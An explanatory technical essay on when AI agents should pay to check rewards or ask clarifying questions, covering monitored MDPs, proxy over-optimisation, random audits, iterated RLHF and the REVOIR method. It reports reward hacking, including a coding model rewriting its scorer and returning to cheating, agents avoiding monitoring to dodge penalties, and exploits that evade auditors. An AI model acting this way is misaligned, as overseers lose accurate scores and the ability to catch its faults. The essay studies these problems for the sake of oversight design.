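In practice, an agent may not be able to check an outcome when it wants to. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a monitor to the usual model of reinforcement learning, a separate process that determines whether the agent sees its reward. The agent's requests to see its reward may fail, and it may have to do something first, such as move to a room with a sensor. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, it receives no feedback, but the spill is just as unwelcome as if the owner were home.

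Parisi and colleagues point out that an agent that treats missing feedback as a reward of zero will conclude that it can avoid penalties by not asking for monitoring. This matters in training because, although active reinforcement learning counts unseen rewards by definition, a designer can't add an unmeasured reward to the training score and has to leave it out or estimate it.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) compares three ways of handling missing rewards. A simulated robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one, and lost 0.2 each time it asked to see its reward. A robot that treated missing rewards as zero never stopped asking, and one that learned only from rewards it had seen kept asking whenever it watered a plant. The third robot trained a reward model on the rewards it had seen and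 used the model's predictions when a reward was missing. It soon stopped asking and earned close to the maximum.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes the same pattern in a corridor where an agent incurs a penalty for pressing a button that turns on monitoring. The best final policy never presses the button, but the agent can't learn that policy without pressing it first.

Agents also shift to their own estimates when they are penalised for measuring their situation rather than their reward. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) penalised an agent for measuring its position. On a simple chain of positions, the agent learned in fewer than 30 episodes to replace every measurement with its own estimate. On a simulated frozen lake, it measured its position 10.5 times per episode but took 18.5 steps to reach the goal,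 compared with 14.0 for an agent that measured at every step. When moves sometimes went wrong at random, an agent that started with too little inclination to measure trusted its estimates too soon and ended up needing more steps and more measurements.

An agent's estimates can also be badly wrong about things it has never checked. In another test by Mohammedalamen and Bowling, the robot saw its rewards only in one half of a room. The other half contained ordinary plants and also cacti, which it should not have watered. Although the cacti looked different to the robot, it watered them about as often as the plants. The robot couldn't ask for feedback there, so the test doesn't show that charging for checks causes such mistakes. But an agent that stopped checking because of a charge couldn't discover them either.

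Caution reduces the damage. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and optimised the robot's policy against the least favourable models in random samples of ten. The cautious robot watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often than a robot that used a single reward model. It watered the unfamiliar plant that had received the most water about a fifth as often as the other robot did. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) likewise recommends acting on the worst plausible assumption about rewards that an agent can never see.

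### Checking what a search has selected

The proof that an agent should check first and then stop assumes that the options stay the same. Optimisation changes them, so a reward model that did well on the original outputs may fail on the new ones, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which a model could rewrite the program that scored it. The model first tried to cheat and failed, then solved the tasks properly, and returned to cheating when that brought more reward than improving its solutions. Anyone who stopped checking while the model was solving the tasks properly would have missed the return to cheating.

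An invented example shows how this affects the decision to check. An exploit is a draft that scores highly but lowers the tenant's true reward by 100 points. Checking a draft before the letter goes out deducts 8 points. The check always catches an exploit, and the service then sends a sound letter instead. Exploits make up 2% of the assistant's ordinary drafts, but their share of the selected drafts grows to 10% and then 69% as optimisation pressure rises. These last two shares are the same as those of the bad answer at two of the temperatures in Gans's three-output example.

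Each check deducts 8 points. A check is worth 2 points at the ordinary exploit rate, 10 under moderate pressure and 69 under heavy pressure. An assistant that uses the ordinary rate values every check at 2 points, so it never checks. Under heavy pressure, skipping the check saves 8 points per letter but loses an average of 69. An assistant that accounts for selection will check whenever exploits make up more than 8% of the selected drafts.

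If an exploit outscores every other draft, best-of-*n* raises the share of exploits among selected drafts from 2% to 1 − 0.98^*n*. That is 7.8% for four candidates, 9.6% for five and 69% for 58, so checking is worthwhile with five or more. A real assistant may not know the ordinary rate or which drafts the proxy overrates, but it can estimate the share of exploits among selected drafts by checking a sample of them. Twenty checks cost 160 points and would catch about 14 exploits under heavy pressure. An assistant certain that the rate is 2% would never order these checks, so it would not discover its mistake.

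### Setting the charge below or above the real cost

The designer can charge the assistant more or less for a check than its real cost of 8 points. The table is for an assistant that estimates the share of exploits correctly and checks whenever the expected saving exceeds the charge. Each cell gives the gap per letter, followed by the total loss, which is the gap plus the real cost of any check. Net value is higher when the total loss is smaller.

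| Charge per check | 2% exploits | 10% exploits | 69% exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gap 0, total 8 | gap 0, total 8 | gap 0, total 8 |
| 8 | gap 2, total 2 | gap 0, total 8 | gap 0, total 8 |
| 20 | gap 2, total 2 | gap 10, total 10 | gap 0, total 8 |
| 80 | gap 2, total 2 | gap 10, total 10 | gap 69, total 69 |

Raising the charge never narrows the gap. Net value is highest when the charge equals the real cost. Too low a charge leads to unnecessary checks, which waste at most 8 points each, while too high a charge leads to missed checks, which can each lose up to 92 points more than checking would have. A designer who is unsure of the real cost should therefore lean towards a low charge, unless nearly all the drafts are low-risk.

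The best charge is also lower if the assistant underestimates the risk. An assistant that believes the 2% rate will check only if the charge is below 2 points. At a charge of 1, it checks every letter, which cuts the total loss under heavy pressure from 69 points to 8. If exploits really are rare, the same charge wastes 6 points per letter.

### Charging for search instead of checks

A designer can also charge for each draft the scoring model rates. This limits the search without changing the price of checking true outcomes.

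Suppose the true values of the sound drafts in the example are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and the proxy scores these drafts exactly. An exploit has a true value of −100 and a proxy score of 40. The table shows what best-of-n achieves if nobody checks the result.

| Candidates | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −2.0 |
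| 3 | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 23.8 | −14.8 |
| 67 | 35.8 | −68 |

An assistant that maximises its proxy score minus the charges draws about 67 candidates when the charge is 0.1 points per candidate. When the charge is 3 points, it draws three, because a fourth would raise the expected proxy score by only 2.3. Drawing three also gives the highest true value. This charge narrows the gap even though it is far above the real cost of writing and scoring a draft, which is almost nothing. But to set it, the designer has to know roughly how many candidates give the highest true value.

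*Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2015) studies a similar decision, in which an employer chooses how many job candidates to interview. Interviewing more candidates makes it more likely that the best of them will be good, but each interview costs money. If the assessments are noisy, the candidate who is rated highest may not be the best.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) describes a program that generates language model outputs one at a time and stops when another is unlikely to improve the result enough to justify the extra computation. In experiments, it matched the scores of ordinary best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer outputs. Reward models supplied the scores, so the experiments did not test whether people would prefer the outputs.

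A system can also search widely with a cheap score and pay to check only a few candidates. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) models this approach. The system generates a fixed pool of candidates, ranks them using free information, such as how often the same answer recurs, and then buys evidence before choosing. In the invented example, the service could draw 25 drafts and have the lawyer check them from the top until she finds a sound one. That takes 1.5 checks on average and gives a net value of about 7.6, compared with 2.1 for three drafts and no checks. Affordable checks therefore make it worthwhile to search more widely.

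The lawyer in this example never makes a mistake, but a language model's accuracy as a checker depends on the size of the pool. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that language-model judges were worse at picking the verified best result from a set than at choosing between it and one alternative. The most accurate set-ups were among the more expensive ones, but price alone did not determine accuracy.

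### Random audits

In Robert Townsend's 1979 economic model of costly state verification, one party to a contract knows an outcome, such as a borrower's income, and the other must pay to check it. Under one solution, which resembles an ordinary loan, the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender investigates only if the borrower reports being unable to pay it. Random audits can cost even less, because the prospect of an audit may be enough to keep the borrower honest.

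Suppose an agent gains 5 points from an unnoticed exploit and loses 95 if an auditor finds it. The exploit loses points on average if the chance of an audit is above 5%. At 8 points per audit, deterring the exploit takes an average of just over 0.4 points per letter, whereas checking every letter takes 8.

The rule for active reinforcement learning doesn't count this benefit. Once audits deter all exploits, each audit finds a sound letter and reveals nothing new, so its value of information is zero. An overseer who followed the rule would cancel the audits, and the agent would again gain from exploits. The overseer has to commit to random checks in advance, and the agent must not be able to choose when they happen, as it can in active reinforcement learning.

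The analogy with AI training is imperfect because an employee who hears about audits can change their behaviour before one takes place, while training adjusts a model through the rewards it receives. If 2% of outputs are exploits and auditors check 5% of outputs, they will catch about one exploit per 1,000 outputs. A training run of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of including no caught exploits. The average reward still favours honesty if the penalty is large enough, but the model may need a long run to learn to be honest.

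The audits in Townsend's model also reveal the truth, whereas an AI system may learn to produce exploits that its auditors miss. Designers do have one advantage over lenders, because they can subtract a penalty of any size, while a lender can't take more than the borrower owns.

### When only part of the job is measurable

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives can do harm when part of a job is hard to measure. A teacher paid by test results may spend less time developing students' curiosity or character. If these tasks compete for the teacher's time, the employer may do better with weaker incentives for test results, or even a fixed salary.

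*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) applies related reasoning to scientists. Reviewers check a paper's real merit with probability *q* and otherwise judge it by a proxy, such as its presentation. An author devotes a share *e* of their effort to sound work and the rest to the proxy, and receives *f*(*e*) + (1 − *q*)γ(1 − *e*), where *f* is the return on sound work and γ is the return per unit of effort on the proxy when nobody checks. The author stops adding sound work when the extra return on it falls to (1 − *q*)γ. If the extra return is no higher than that even at the start, the author does no sound work.

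For example, let *f*(*e*) be 2*e* − *e*² and γ be 2.5. Authors put all their effort into sound work if reviewers check every paper, half if they check 60%, and none if they check 20%. If reviewers only have time to check 600 papers and submissions rise from 1,000 to 3,000, the share they check falls from 60% to 20%, and authors stop putting effort into sound work.

The scores may show little sign of over-optimisation. In the model of You and colleagues, the correlation between a paper's score and its merit is 1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*), where *r* is the variance of the proxy's error divided by the variance of merit. With *r* = 0.1 and 20% of papers checked (*q* = 0.2), the correlation is still 0.97. The model is simple, and the result uses no data on how authors behave.

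For an AI system, weaker incentives correspond to less optimisation pressure. This comparison is also limited, because a teacher on a fixed salary may still care about the children's curiosity, while a lightly optimised model keeps the behaviour it had before training, good or bad.

### Renewing the reward model during training

Designers can also use human judgements to update the proxy during training, one of the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that several teams working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did this because their reward models became unreliable as the outputs improved. They collected new judgements on the latest outputs, retrained the reward model and optimised again, which worked but was slow and expensive.

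In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured what each round of RLHF adds. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model over four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. Each round began with comparisons of the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions.

With a single round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and it became negative. After four rounds of renewal, it stayed positive at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original language model. The proxy and gold scores also moved closer together with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and slight over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method.

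Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. By the fourth round there was four times as much data as in the first, so the improvement was partly due to quantity. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than those from the first round, which is good evidence that fresh judgements help even when the amount of data stays the same.

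Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the original language model. When they instead continued from the previous round's model, it didn't recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier models worked better than continuing, but the most over-optimised runs still didn't recover.

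Gao and colleagues' formula implied that splitting one run into several rounds, each continuing from the last, would raise the true reward. That gain is less certain if each round is long enough to cause over-optimisation, as Wolf and colleagues' rounds of 6,000 training steps were. Wolf and colleagues conclude that designers who continue from an earlier model should take particular care to stop early.

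The gold model made these judgements quickly. At forty minutes per comparison, the housing lawyer would need 667 hours for each round of 1,000, and by the fourth round that time would bring little further improvement.

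## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

A clarifying question often takes less of people's time than a check. The tenant with the broken boiler needs two minutes to answer a question, while the lawyer needs twenty to do a check. Whether the question is worth even two minutes depends on what the assistant would do without the answer.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game that gives an agent a reason to ask. A person and a robot act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. Researchers now call this an assistance game. It consists of:

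- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set of possible goals θ, and a reward that depends on the state, the actions and θ
- a prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and goal
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

The starting state and θ are drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both see the state, act and observe the other's action. The robot's choices can depend on the states and actions it has seen, but not on the rewards, so it must learn about θ from what the person does or says. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. An answer is therefore useful only if it changes that belief in a way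 that changes what one of the players does.

In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot would infer a clear preference and make 90 more, for a total of 47.8 points. If the person instead made one of each, the robot would infer indifference and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither is an explicit goal.

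Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that ordinary training with human feedback gives a model little incentive to ask clarifying questions, because it trains the model to produce highly rated single responses.

An agent may even gain by not asking if its score comes from its own current estimate of the reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes an agent that is unsure which of two careers to pursue. It can ask a parent, who would say "doctor", but the reward for becoming a doctor is small, while the other career would bring a reward of 10 if it were the right one. Until the agent asks, it gives both possibilities equal weight, so it pursues the other career without asking and expects half of 10, minus 0.1 for the effort, or 4.9. Its true reward is −0.1, and it could have earned 0.9 as a doctor. In an assistance game, the agent's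 score depends on the true θ whether it asks or not, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

### The rule for asking

Suppose the agent has a belief *b* about what the person wants. The value of acting now, *V*(*b*), is the highest expected reward that any action offers under that belief. After an answer *y* the agent has a new belief *b*ₓ, where *x* = *y*, and can choose the best action for that. It should ask when

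(average of *V*(*b*ₓ) over the possible answers) − (cost of asking and answering) > *V*(*b*)

The average minus *V*(*b*) is the value of information. If the agent's beliefs are correct, this value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to language-model agents. At each turn, the agent calculates the value of several questions, asks the best one if its value exceeds its cost, and otherwise acts.

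The tenant with the broken boiler wants either the repair or a way out of the contract. The right letter is worth 50 points and the wrong one nothing. A question costs 6 points, including the tenant's time, and the tenant answers correctly. If the tenant has an 80% chance of wanting the repair, a repair letter has an expected value of 40 points. Asking first guarantees the right letter and yields 50 − 6 = 44, so the assistant should ask. The table varies the prior, the stakes and the cost of asking.

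| Chance of wanting the repair | Value of the right letter | Cost of the question | Act now | Ask first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 6 | 40 | 44 | ask |
| 90% | 50 | 6 | 45 | 44 | act |
| 90% | 200 | 6 | 180 | 194 | ask |
| 80% | 50 | 12 | 40 | 38 | act |

Suppose the likelier intent has probability *p*, and the right letter is worth *D* more than the wrong one. An answer that fully settles the intent is then worth (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the value the assistant loses on average if it doesn't ask. With *D* = 50 and a cost of 6, asking is worthwhile only when *p* is below 88%.

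The assistant should therefore ask when the chance of the repair is between 12% and 88%. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early scheduling program that worked in a similar way. LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing.

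The two limits can differ. If the assistant wrongly gives notice for a tenant who wanted the repair, the tenant may lose their home. If that mistake is worth −200, the assistant should be 97.6% sure that the tenant wants to leave before it gives notice without asking, but it still needs to be only 88% sure for a repair letter.

A question is less valuable when some action works fairly well under both intents. Suppose the assistant could send a letter that demands the repair and reserves the right to leave, worth 45 points either way. At 80%, it should send the letter, because asking yields only 44 points.

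### Stakes and confidence

A simpler policy is to ask until the agent reaches a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%. Dong and colleagues show the weakness of this policy with two guessing games. Correctly identifying an animal earned 1 point, and correctly identifying a patient's disease earned 10. Each question lost the agent 0.05 points in both games. In one animal game, the agent that used the value of information stopped after 8 questions and correctly guessed an alpaca with 55% confidence. The agent with the 90% threshold asked 17 questions to reach the same guess. In one diagnosis, the threshold agent stopped after 9 questions and named the wrong disease, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and named a different disease.

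These were single games, and the pattern is less clear in the averages. GPT-4.1 asked more questions about animals under the value-of-information rule than under the 90% threshold (11.5 compared with 8.5), but it also guessed correctly more often. Raising the cost of a question from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changed the number GPT-4.1 asked, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's animal questions from 8.5 to 4.2.

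The rule failed when the penalty for asking was high. When each question deducted 0.20 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With correct estimates, an agent following the rule can't do worse on average than one that never asks, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The agent must therefore have overestimated what its questions would gain. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

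### Information gain and value of information

Many methods choose questions by information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), for example, selects the questions with the highest expected information gain about the true reward. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight have 3 bits.

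A question can reveal a lot about a person without changing any decision. The table gives three questions that the advice service might ask.

| Question | Possible answers | Loss from guessing wrong | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do you like most about the flat? | eight, equally likely | 0 points | 3 bits | 0 points |
| Should we write by post or email? | two, equally likely | 0.2 points | 1 bit | 0.1 points |
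| Do you want the repair or to leave? | repair 90%, leave 10% | 200 points | 0.47 bits | 20 points |

The two measures rank the questions in opposite orders. An assistant that maximised information gain would ask what the tenant likes about the flat, even though the answer would not change the letter.

According to *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), reducing uncertainty about the reward can waste expensive questions. The paper's method instead seeks information about which policy is best, though the paper notes that even this matters only if the plausible candidates differ significantly in value. For example, if post and email are almost equally good, asking which is better gains almost nothing.

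An agent can often act well while knowing little about a person. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan (2012) chose questions by how much they reduced regret, the possible loss from acting on incomplete knowledge of the reward. This produced near-optimal policies without specifying the whole reward function precisely.

### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn the ask-or-act rule into a procedure for language models called REVOIR. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which exists as a 1947 film, a 1994 remake and several television versions. REVOIR then works as follows:

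1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR divides each score by the total to get a probability.
2. The model drafts an answer and rates it against each interpretation. The average rating, weighted by the probabilities, minus any cost of the answer, is the value of acting now.
3. The model proposes five questions. For each question and each interpretation, it simulates the reply of a user who meant that, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates it. The average of these ratings, minus the costs of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
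4. REVOIR asks the best question if its value exceeds that of acting now. After a real reply, it starts again from the first step.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it undervalues questions that help only in combination. An agent that considers one check at a time stops checking too early for the same reason.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also show that information gain is a special case of their calculation. The value of asking equals the information gain if asking carries no penalty and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true intent, rather than the reward for a good answer. The agent then benefits from being more certain, even if this doesn't change its answer.

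### When the person can correct the assistant

Acting can also produce information, because the user may object to the result. REVOIR then adds a term to the value of acting now: the chance of a correction multiplied by the expected value of a second attempt minus the cost of the correction. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely interpretation.

In the boiler example, suppose the assistant shows the tenant a draft before it goes to the landlord. If the draft is wrong, the tenant loses 8 points by reading and correcting it, and the second draft is right. With an 80% chance that the tenant wants the repair, drafting first yields 50 − 0.2 × 8 = 48.4 points on average, compared with 44 for asking first. Drafting first does better because the tenant loses points only when the guess is wrong, rather than every time. Asking is better only if the tenant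 would lose more than 30 points by making a correction, which could easily happen if the letter had already reached the landlord.

### Results with simulated users

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions like the one about Santa. GPT-4o-mini played the user, who knew the right meaning, and also graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, when its first answer ended the conversation. The word budget is how long a message can be without being penalised. ReAct is a common method in which the model writes a short thought before each action and decides when to ask.

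| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| Information gain, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| ReAct, given the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

With the smallest budget, REVOIR did about as well as ReAct while asking half as many questions. The version that maximised information gain kept asking questions without giving better answers. The differences in correctness are small, so the clearer benefit is asking fewer questions.

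When users could correct the answers, REVOIR relied on their corrections. With the largest budget, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, for a total of 3.9. When corrections were impossible, it asked 5.6 questions. ReAct asked more questions when corrections were available, 4.5 instead of 3.8. The version that maximised information gain asked slightly fewer with the largest budget, 8.5 instead of 9.1, but corrections brought its total to 10.2. With the smallest budget, REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct the answers, but its total including corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

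A model can sometimes cover several meanings of an ambiguous question instead of asking which one the user meant. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned and then answered directly, it scored higher than every method that asked a clarifying question. Its answers tended to cover several meanings, for example by listing the actors from four versions of a film. The grader did not deduct points for length, so the result doesn't show whether users would prefer such answers.

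The other test, ADAPT, uses household tasks such as making an omelette for someone whose preferences are hidden. That person might want non-dairy milk, for example, or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of preferences that the result satisfies. All the methods in the table use Llama-3.1-70B, and the fine-tuned policy is a version of that model trained on when to ask. "Familiar" people are those whose preferences were available either for training that policy or in REVOIR's examples.

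| Method | Familiar people | New people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, 13 to 15 percentage points more than the fine-tuned policy, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It beat the policy of always asking by 5 to 7 points. But its prompt contained complete preference profiles of the familiar people, so the 56.0% for new people is the fairer figure. Without the profiles, it satisfied about as many preferences as the policy of always asking and asked a tenth as many questions.

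REVOIR's results also depended heavily on how it represented its beliefs. The results in the table come from a version that kept a separate probability for each preference. Without examples, a version that compared complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. The ask-or-act rule therefore explains only part of the good results.

Neither test penalised short questions much. CondAmbigQA had no penalty for messages within the word budget, and ADAPT deducted 0.0005 per question on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. REVOIR asked few questions mainly because it estimated that further answers would not help. A separate analysis of CondAmbigQA subtracted a penalty for each clarification from the final score and chose each method's best settings for that penalty. REVOIR scored highest at most penalty sizes.

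Neither test involved real users, but people reviewed some of the CondAmbigQA conversations. They agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. The automated grader agreed with them in 41 of the 57 cases where they preferred one of two answers.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before each step when it used ReAct. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. More reasoning can't establish which version of the film a user has in mind, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use it to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they need to know more.

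ReAct had no stated penalty for asking a question, so the models weren't asking less to avoid one. Their instructions were to ask only if a clarification would help substantially, and asking less reduced correctness compared with REVOIR.

### How people decide whether to ask

People also weigh their uncertainty against the effort of each reply. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants chose replies in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The menu was short or long, and the customer either almost certainly preferred one kind of drink or was equally likely to want either. Uncertainty about the customer's taste made participants more likely to ask when the menu was long, but they tended to list everything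 when it was short.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, the average loss from giving the best immediate reply instead of the reply one would choose with full information. This equals the value of a complete answer. In their model, a list of the right kind of drink is worth 1, a list of the wrong kind 0, and the full list 1 − δ, where δ is the penalty for reciting it. From participants' choices, they estimated that the penalty was 0.32 for a long menu and 0.11 for a short one, and that the chance of the customer wanting the less likely kind of drink was 49% or 17%.

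When the menu is long and the bartender is unsure of the customer's taste, the best immediate reply is to list every drink, which has an expected regret of 0.32. If the bartender is fairly sure of the customer's taste, listing one kind of drink has an expected regret of 0.17. When the menu is short, the full list is best whether or not the bartender is sure, and the expected regret is 0.11 either way, so learning the customer's taste would help only a little. The model predicts that people ask more often as regret rises, and it fitted people's choices better than versions that ignored either uncertainty or cost. It did not explain some patterns, such as a tendency to pick the kind of drink mentioned last in the scene.

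Another experiment asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to act on an instruction or ask a clarifying question. In one scene, a friend wants a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen that has one, two or three cabinets. In a scene with higher stakes, a mistake means breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points compared with none, but more uncertainty had no further effect. Higher stakes raised it by only 4.5 points. When a mistake is irreversible, people seem to respond to stakes much less than they would if they followed the rule.

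Tsvilodub and colleagues used hypothetical scenes and did not vary the drawbacks of asking, such as delay or embarrassment. Their study is therefore good evidence that people ask more when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, but not that they weigh those consequences correctly against the drawbacks of asking.

### When the agent's own estimates are wrong

REVOIR rates its drafts with its own reward model, which is another proxy. Suppose the wrong letter is worth nothing to the tenant, but the model gives it 40 points because it is courteous and well organised. The right letter scores 50. With an 80% chance that the tenant wants the repair, the calculated value of asking is 0.2 × (50 − 40) = 2 points, but the real value is 10. If asking carries a 6-point penalty, the assistant sends the repair letter when it should have asked. Drafting more letters could make this worse, because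 the search favours drafts that the model overrates under every interpretation. Reward models can also exaggerate the difference between letters, which leads to unnecessary questions.

A deeper problem is that the agent's list of possible intents may leave out the real one. The original assistance game assumes that both players know the prior, so the human's goal is always one the agent has considered. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same assumption, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) works with a fixed, finite set of preferences. Dong and colleagues gave their agents the full lists of 100 animals and 15 diseases. REVOIR has to produce its own list, which has only five entries for an ambiguous question.

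Suppose the assistant's list contains only a repair, at 95%, and a rent reduction, at 5%, but the tenant wants to leave. The tenant's answer to a question would raise the value of the letter from 0 to 50, far more than the cost of 6 for asking. But asking seems to be worth only 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points, because every simulated tenant wants something on the list and so none replies "I want to leave".

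The assistant underestimates the value of an answer even before it subtracts the charge for asking, so lowering the charge doesn't correct the estimate. A charge of 2 would make the assistant ask in this case. But if one letter could demand both the repair and the rent reduction, the assistant would calculate that an answer was worth nothing and wouldn't ask at any positive charge.

A real answer can add an interpretation that the list was missing. REVOIR proposes new interpretations after each reply, so it can add a tenant's wish to leave once the tenant mentions it, but that only happens if the assistant asks or the tenant objects. The form of the question also matters. Dong and colleagues restrict their agents to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable. A tenant asked to choose between a repair and a rent reduction can't say that they want to leave, unless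 "neither" is an option. If the agent can't use such an answer, the question may be worth less than the agent calculates.

The agent doesn't always need a written list of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant used a neural network to predict the goal from the builder's actions. With a simulated builder, it raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80% and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a builder who wanted something quite different.

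The advice service could reserve some probability for "something else", meaning an intent the assistant hasn't listed. If the assistant sets this at 15% and assumes that its drafts are worthless in that case, the possibility adds 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 points to the value of asking an open question. That alone is more than the 6 points lost by asking. But the right percentage depends on how often the assistant's lists are incomplete, and an assistant that seldom asks and receives no corrections has little evidence about that.

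## Training agents with penalties or bonuses for asking

REVOIR calculates the value of a question each time it might ask one. Designers can instead train an assistant to ask at the right moments by adding a penalty or bonus for questions to its reward. This penalty or bonus is itself a proxy, so an assistant can often raise its score without helping the person more.

| What the designer adds to the reward | What can score well without helping the tenant |
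|---|---|
| A fixed penalty per question | Guessing what the tenant wants, or packing six questions into one |
| A penalty that depends on the type of question | Asking a cheap question in place of the one that would settle the matter |
| A bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous | Asking anything at all, even something the tenant's letter already answers |
| A penalty for answering too soon | Questioning a tenant whose letter was perfectly clear |
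| The result of the task minus the costs of the conversation | Taking up time that the designer forgot to count |

### A fixed penalty per question

Experiments that vary the charge itself and measure task success at each level would show most directly whether charging helps, but they are hard to find. The closest is by Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*. Their assistant receives a price for questions at the start of each conversation, and its reward is

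accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. The assistant can answer directly, answer several interpretations at once, or ask one question first. Without the penalty for words, the assistant could avoid the penalty for questions by listing an answer to every possible meaning.

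Berant and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, as the assistant and had a second model play the user. They generated many conversations at each penalty level, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and trained the assistant on good examples of that sequence. The table shows the share of conversations in which the assistant asked the user a question, using AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Google's Gemini models were given the penalties in their instructions but were not trained this way.

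| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

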